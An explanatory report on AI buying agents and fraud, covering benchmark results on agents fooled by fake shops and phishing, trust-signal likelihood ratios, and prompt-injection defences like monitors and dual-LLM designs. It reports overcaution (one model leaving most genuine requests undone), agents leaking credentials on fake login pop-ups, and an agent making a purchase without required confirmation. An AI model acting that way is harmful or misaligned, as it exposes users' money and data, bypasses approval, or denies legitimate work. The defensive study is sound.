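Urgency was the least effective of the five tricks, though it still worked 62.6% of the time. Roy and colleagues compared matched pairs of sites with and without countdowns and similar cues, and found no reliable difference. Some models became more careful when the user was in a hurry. In CredLeakBench, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked details in 44.3% of cases after a neutral request but in 25.0% after an urgent one, perhaps because urgency looks like a sign of fraud.

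Fraudsters can also invent a reason to log in. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding pop-ups to copies of real pages, with a false notice that the user had to log in to continue. Agents running four older models entered sensitive data in 86% of runs on average.

Wu, Hong and colleagues also tested a defence in which a separate program, rather than the agent itself, looks for signs of fraud. Before the agent can act, the program compares each page with facts the user has supplied, and each action with the limits of the task. It reduced successful attacks by 78.1%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. The program uses a language model for its comparisons, so it can make mistakes too, and it missed some contradictions on pages with a lot of text. Safety instructions in the agent's own prompt were the weakest defence in the comparison.

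### From the test to real purchases

Every ScamWorld run began on the scam site, so the test doesn't measure how often agents find such sites through a search, or whether they would choose a cheap fake over several honest shops. Its 22% figure is therefore not the chance that an agent's purchase ends in fraud.

The rebuilt sites may also be easier or harder to judge than real ones. The researchers made sure that evidence of fraud was visible, whereas real criminals try to hide it. Some fake reviews and seals appeared only on the scam sites, which could have helped agents identify those sites. In 817 of the 1,700 runs in which the agent detected the fraud, it stopped before any of the decisive evidence was on screen, so it must have reacted to something else. Removing the fake reviews, seals and team pages raised the deception rate by 5 points, though that could be chance.

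Agents may behave differently if they suspect a test. Gemini 3.8 Flash speculated about being evaluated in 70% of its runs. Excluding all runs with such speculation changed each model's rate by at most 8 percentage points.

ScamWorld has no human baseline, so it can't show whether agents fall for fraudulent sites more often than human buyers do. Litvak cites simulations in which roughly 9% to 20% of people fell for phishing. Some of the agents' rates look similar, but responding to a phishing message is a different task from completing a purchase on a fake site.

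Most of the models ScamWorld tested are the smaller, cheaper ones in their families. CredLeakBench tested two larger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. When asked to sort an inbox without being told to log in anywhere, both models leaked details in only 1.8% of the phishing cases. But Opus left 88.3% of the genuine requests undone, and Sonnet left 63.8%.

Leaving a request undone is sometimes acceptable. In the 768 CredLeakBench runs where phishing emails concerned real tasks, Opus never leaked anything, and it referred the matter to the user in 722. It never completed a task on the genuine site, although it could have done so in 672 runs. A dental practice might be happy with that response to an unexpected bill, as long as the agent didn't also refer every routine glove order.

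Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 did as well as or better than Opus 4.8 across its safety tests for agents, and improved most at resisting planted commands, including during web browsing. This improvement may not help against fake shops, which don't need to plant a command when the user has already told the agent to buy something.

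## Which signals should decide

An agent that decides from scratch whether to trust each page will sometimes pay a fraudster. Its operator can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which evidence can justify a payment. That choice depends on how much more likely a genuine party is than an impostor to show each signal.

### The likelihood ratio

Suppose an email offers the practice a link for ordering from Northfield. The office manager expects four in five such emails to be genuine, so the odds are 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the odds after the agent has seen a signal:

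posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(signal | genuine party) ÷ P(signal | impostor)

The vertical bar means "given". A ratio above 1 raises the probability that the party is genuine, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

The figures in the next two cases are invented. First, suppose the linked page displays a trust seal, a picture meant to certify good conduct. Anyone can copy the picture. If 30% of genuine suppliers and 30% of impostors display one, the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.30 = 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

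Now suppose the server behind the link proves it holds the private key that matches Northfield's stored public key. The real Northfield passes this test 98% of the time and fails only when it has just replaced its key. An impostor passes once in 10,000 attempts, when it has stolen the key. The ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,800, which raises the odds to 39,200 to 1. If the server fails the test, the ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.9999, or about 0.02, and the chance that the party is genuine drops from 80% to about 7%.

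Each ratio applies to one question and one kind of adversary. A key match doesn't change the odds that the gloves will split, because Northfield holds the same key whether it is honest or not. It also doesn't help distinguish Northfield from a thief who is known to have the key.

Multiplying ratios is also risky because it assumes the signals are independent. Ten weak signals with a ratio of 1.5 each would multiply to about 58, but a forger who clones Northfield's website gets its logo, reviews, seal and polite customer service text all at once. An agent that combines many weak signals will therefore be most confident about the best copies. Nobody knows the ratios accurately either, so the practice should use the test to choose its rules, not to calculate a score for every order.

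### Trust seals in practice

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) measured the ratio for two real seals by comparing the certifiers' membership lists with safety ratings for about half a million popular websites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, where Edelman sat on the advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

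TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, had certified 874 of 516,183 good sites (0.17%) and 50 of 13,198 bad ones (0.38%). Good sites were about 0.45 times as likely as bad ones to have a certificate, so a certified site was less likely to be good than an uncertified one. Bad sites apparently had more reason to seek the certificate, and TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants reported about themselves. Forgery can't explain the difference, because Edelman used TRUSTe's own list of members.

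TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an earlier version appeared, replying that about 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Those figures show that TRUSTe did some checking, but not how many bad sites got through.

BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and its privacy seal had a ratio of about 2.4, but that estimate is based on only three bad sites with the seal. When Edelman looked only at sites with web forms or downloads, the association turned negative, though not significantly.

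A ratio can also get worse as a signal becomes popular. In January 1998, none of TRUSTe's 28 certified sites was bad by Edelman's measure, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. This history is rough because Edelman applied recent safety ratings to the earlier lists. If agents began to trust a particular badge, fraudsters would have a new reason to get it.

### What each signal can do

The table applies the test to the signals an agent might meet. "Decide" means the signal may settle identity or the payment destination. "Suspicion only" means a bad result should stop or slow an order, but a good result should not approve one.

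| Signal | What it proves | Who can forge or misuse it | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host name equals the one on record, over https | The operator controls the recorded address | Someone who takes over the site or buys the lapsed domain | Decide |
| Match with a stored key | The other side holds the private key | A thief with the key | Decide |
| Saved login or passkey for this domain | The domain equals the stored one | The same people as for a host name | Decide |
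| Account number or wallet address equals the one on record | The money goes where the principal approved | Someone who got a false entry into the records | Decide where to pay |
| Credential from an accepted issuer | The issuer confirmed a stated fact about a key's holder | A careless issuer, or a thief with either party's key | Decide, if it covers the expected identifier |
| Signed cart, agent card or web request | A certain key signed it | Anyone can sign with their own key | Decide, if the key or its domain is on record |
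| Entry in a name registry or public log | Who registered that exact name | Anyone who registers a similar name | Decide, if the exact name is on record |
| Company certificate (EV) | A company with this registration number exists | Anyone who registers a company of the same name | Decide, if the number is on record |
| Edge name from a known contact | The contact uses this name for this identifier | A mistaken contact, or a thief with the contact's account | Decide a small first order, with a person's approval |
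| Ordinary web certificate | Its holder controlled the domain | Any domain owner can get one | Suspicion only, if missing or invalid |
| Resemblance to a known domain | The two addresses look alike | A forger can choose an unrelated address | Suspicion only |
| Domain age and WHOIS details | When someone registered the domain, and what they wrote | A patient forger, or the buyer of an old domain | Suspicion only |
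| Payee name check | The account holder's name matches the name entered | A thief who supplies the name | Suspicion only |
| Hardware proof of the running software | Which code the machine loaded | Someone who hijacks that code with planted text | Suspicion only |
| A model's opinion of a page or card | The text resembles honest or dishonest text | A forger who copies honest text | Suspicion only |
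| Ratings | Some accounts gave these scores | A seller with false customers | Suspicion only |
| Merchant account for cards | An acquirer accepted the business | A fraudster with a new company | None before payment, because the buyer can't see it |
| Search ranking, or an address from a model's memory | A program linked the name to the address | Anyone who games the search or registers an invented domain | Untrusted data |
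| Display name, logo, card text or trust seal | Somebody published it | Anyone | Untrusted data |
| Payment details on a page or invoice | Somebody wrote them there | Anyone who can edit the page or the invoice | Untrusted data |

Nearly every signal that an agent may use to decide whether to trust a party involves a comparison with something its principal already holds. For example, a public key is authoritative if it matches the practice's record for Northfield, but the same key is worthless if its only source is the email requesting payment.

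Good ratings can still help the agent choose among suppliers whose identities it has already checked.

### A procedure for each order

The practice's agent could apply these roles in six steps.

1. Look up the name in the principal's own records. If there is one match, go to step 3. If there are several, ask the principal which one they mean.
2. If there is no match, get an identifier from a source the principal already trusts, such as a paid invoice, an introduction from a contact, or a credential from an accepted issuer. Treat search results only as candidates. A person approves the new record.
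3. Authenticate the party against the record.
4. Only then release the login, permissions and money, and only as much as this order needs.
5. Stop if a name is ambiguous, a key or account number has changed, or an expected protection is missing. Continue only after the principal has confirmed the change through contact details already on record.
6. Require stronger evidence as the possible loss grows.

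The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because software that attaches a login before establishing the other party's identity may send that login to the wrong party. Step 5 has to stop the software because, as Kumar argues about duplicate agent names, a warning doesn't protect anyone if the software can carry on.

Step 6 depends on how much of the money the practice could recover. Suppose a phone call to the supplier takes $10 of staff time and always exposes an impostor. The agent should skip the call only if the chance of an impostor multiplied by the likely loss is below $10. For a bank transfer that can't be recovered, the chance must be below 2.5% if the amount is $400 and below 0.33% if it is $3,000. If the practice pays $400 by card and expects to recover 80% of it through a dispute, the likely loss is $80 and the limit rises to 12.5%.

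The practice should confirm unusually large payments through a separate channel, even when the key matches. In the earlier example, the chance of an impostor after a key match was about 1 in 39,000, so even a $50,000 order would have an expected loss of only $1.28, and the call looks unnecessary in all three cases. But that chance depends on the invented rate of stolen keys, and a thief with a stolen key will save it for a large order.

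### Two orders from Northfield

Suppose that the practice has never bought from Northfield, and the office manager asks the agent to try it for gloves.

The agent finds no record, so it runs a search and lists the wholesaler, the hardware shop and the marketplace seller as candidates. The accountant's shared directory links the name "Northfield Supplies" to northfieldsupplies.example. A glove manufacturer whose key the practice already holds has issued that domain's owner a credential as an authorised distributor. The two sources are reasonably independent, because a forger would have to mislead both the accountant and the manufacturer. The office manager approves a record for the domain.

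The agent's software opens the site over https, checks the host name, and has Northfield's sales agent prove that it holds the key in the credential. It then releases a one-time card with a $120 limit for a trial order. The card gives the practice a chance to recover its money if the gloves never arrive. Northfield would like future orders paid by bank transfer, but the software doesn't save the account number from the website. The office manager can get it by calling Northfield on the number in the accountant's directory.

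A month later the office manager asks for more gloves, which cost $380. The name now matches one record, which allows reorders up to $400. The host name and key match, so the software places the order without interrupting anyone. The model only had to pick the record and the right glove size.

The following month, Northfield's agent presents a new key. It says Northfield has changed software suppliers, which may well be true. The software holds the order anyway, and the office manager calls the number on record. If the practice is about to run out of gloves, it can buy a box from another supplier in its address book.

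### Keeping strangers' text away from the payment

People disagree about who or what should apply this procedure. Ordinary code could enforce it from outside the model, the model could use its judgement, or a person could confirm each step. Research on prompt injection is relevant to this choice because a planted instruction can change what the model decides.

Some defences train the model to resist such instructions. *SecPO* (2026) puts trusted prompts and untrusted data into separate types of message and uses simulated attacks to train the model to follow only the prompts. Spotlighting, a simpler defence, marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), however, attackers who adapted their methods got past twelve recent defences, including spotlighting.

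Training also leaves part of the identity problem unsolved. SecPO assumes that somebody has told the agent which parts of its input to trust. A model could follow that division perfectly and still accept a false bank account number, because a number on an invoice is a claim, not an instruction.

Other researchers accept that the model will sometimes fail, so they try to limit the damage. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) recommends treating language models as "semi-trusted components". One way to do this is Simon Willison's 2023 dual-LLM pattern, described in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). A privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model puts its answers into variables, which the privileged model can pass along without seeing their contents.

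To order gloves, the privileged model would plan to open the recorded ordering page, have the quarantined model find the price, and order if the price is below $400. If the page included a line about new bank details, only the quarantined model would read it, and that model can't pay anyone. The quarantined model could still report the wrong price.

The pattern keeps planted text from adding steps to the plan, but not from altering the data those steps use. If the plan takes the account number from the page, the money still goes to the thief. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that two newer systems, CaMeL and FIDES, also label each piece of data with its origin and keep data from the wrong origin out of sensitive actions. Such a rule could let a number from a web page fill the glove size field but block it from the payee field.

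*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* studies a similar arrangement, in which every request to use a tool goes through a monitor outside the model. The monitor also protects against fake shops that plant no instructions. A fake glove shop with normal prices may deceive the model completely, but the monitor will refuse the payment because the shop isn't on record.

### The case for the model's judgement

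Code can enforce only rules that somebody has written. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out that CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems all depend on a policy fixed in advance, and asks where that policy will come from. For identity, an address book is a fairly good source, since it can hold a domain, a key, an account number and a spending limit. It is much harder to write code that decides whether a thinner glove at the same price counts as "same as last time".

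Fixed rules also stop some legitimate purchases. If Northfield merges with a competitor and moves to a new domain, the software will block every order until somebody updates the record. *The LLMbda Calculus* warns that systems of this kind often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine those exceptions closely. A busy office might well want a button that accepts new bank details from a web page, which would be such an exception.

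Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes a general case for judgement, because Anthropic wants its models to understand a situation well enough to act sensibly where rules "might fail to anticipate" it. ScamWorld gives this view some support, since one sentence of warning almost eliminated deception in three models. But Anthropic also keeps a few absolute limits, and a ban on paying unapproved parties is a good candidate for one in a buying agent. Code can compare two account numbers perfectly, without the judgement needed to understand a merger.

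OpenAI's approach has more structure but still relies on the model. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, gives each instruction a level of authority according to whether it comes from OpenAI, a developer or a user. This helps a model recognise that a shop can't overrule the office manager, but it doesn't help the model identify the shop.

A case from February 2025 shows the risk of relying on an agent to ask permission. A user asked Operator, OpenAI's early browsing agent, to compare grocery prices. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, the agent bought groceries for $31.43 without the confirmation that OpenAI's rules required. AARP reports that the purchase was a dozen eggs. OpenAI acknowledged the failure. The safeguard apparently depended on the agent stopping to ask. A payment system that required the user's fingerprint would have blocked the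 purchase.

### What AI companies require

The companies have generally set stricter rules where mistakes are harder to undo. OpenAI built Operator to request confirmation before critical actions and to refuse some high-risk tasks. According to AARP, its later ChatGPT agent was meant to ask before making a purchase but refuse bank transfers.

ChatGPT Wallet moves part of the control outside the model. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes its launch on 13 November. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID. The card network issues a token only after this approval. The token is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card. Wahba describes a wallet that pays within limits set by the customer, but Constantin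 reports that OpenAI expects to add such limits over time.

A confirmation like this proves that the user approved a purchase, but it protects against impostors only if the user can tell who the seller is. The screen should therefore show the seller's petname, or a clear notice that the practice has never dealt with that seller.

OpenAI's earlier Instant Checkout used tokens that worked only for a specific merchant and amount, according to VentureBeat. A hijacked agent can't spend such a token elsewhere, but somebody still has to choose the right merchant first.

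For other actions, companies differ in how often they involve a person. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that asks before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. In xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, an automatic review checks every action, and most go ahead without approval. Users can add "Ask first" rules, and xAI recommends explicit boundaries for purchases and transfers. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules and a separate check before an agent acts. ChatGPT users can choose to always allow some kinds of action, but not those that need an additional safety review.

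These rules depend mostly on the kind of action, but for a buyer, who the other party is matters at least as much. A $400 payment to a supplier of six years is routine, but even a $40 payment needs scrutiny if it goes to a stranger using that supplier's name.

### Dividing the decision

Code should make the final decision on identity and payment, because those checks are exact comparisons that a persuasive page can't influence. The model should interpret the request, choose among the records and compare offers. It may also halt an order that looks wrong, but it shouldn't be able to approve one that the code has refused. A page that deceives the model can then remove only the model's extra caution. A person should handle new parties, changed keys and sums above the limit, since these cases often depend on facts that neither the code nor the model has.

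This arrangement still depends on correct records, because if the office manager approves a false domain, the code will send every later order to it.

It also matters who runs the check. A proposal in Fortune (2026) would have the retailer compare each purchase at checkout with a signed record of what the user allowed. An honest retailer would then stop an agent from buying when its user had forbidden purchases, but a fake shop would skip the check. To protect the buyer, the check has to run in the buyer's wallet or bank. The proposal is stronger on bank transfers, for which it suggests fresh confirmation.

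### The costs of strict checking

Strict checking favours suppliers that the practice already uses. Suppose a new seller charges $5 less than Northfield for a $400 order, and approving its record takes $10 of the office manager's time. An agent that considers only one order will stay with Northfield, although twelve monthly orders from the new seller would save $60. The agent should therefore spread the approval cost over the orders it expects to place. Even so, some honest sellers will never get a trial. Edelman makes a similar point about shoppers who miss better matches because they stick to famous names.

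Buyers can be shut out too. Constantin reports that United Airlines planned to block agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. OpenAI warned that some shops block agents without meaning to, and that fraud systems may decline legitimate agent purchases.

Demand for credentials gives power to whoever issues them, and an issuer that earns more by approving more members has little reason to be strict. TRUSTe's income came from the companies it certified, which it charged up to $7,999 a year. Edelman found that it had revoked two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe concluded that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything. Careful checks, however, are slow and expensive. BBBOnLine was stricter than TRUSTe, but it issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applicants and later closed the programme to new applicants.

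Legal requirements would increase this power. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by identifiable people and run by AI agents. Each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate to count legally as the company's. That would help the practice find out who is responsible for a bad order, but a registry that could refuse or withdraw certificates could also stop a business from trading. The practice can limit its dependence by accepting credentials from several issuers and not requiring them from suppliers it already knows.

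Checks can also reveal who trades with whom. Fortune's proposal gives each job a reference number so that investigators can piece together what happened. Because even a random number can link a person's activity across services, the proposal recommends short-lived references that only the companies involved can see. Similarly, if the practice asks the glove manufacturer before each order whether Northfield's credential is still valid, the manufacturer learns how often the practice buys. Downloading the manufacturer's full list of revoked credentials avoids this. An address book on the practice's own computer reveals the least, because the software can check it without contacting anyone.

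Finally, people stop reading requests when they get too many. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that a proposed standard for getting people's consent to agents' actions could keep up with the agents. Suppose the practice's agent sends, creates or changes 40 things a day, and one in 5,000 is part of a fraud. If the office manager has to approve them all, they will see a fraudulent request about once every four months, after thousands of harmless ones. If they have to approve only new or changed payees, and there are two of those a month, they will see eight requests in four months. One of those eight will be the fraud, as long as every fraud needs a new or changed payee.
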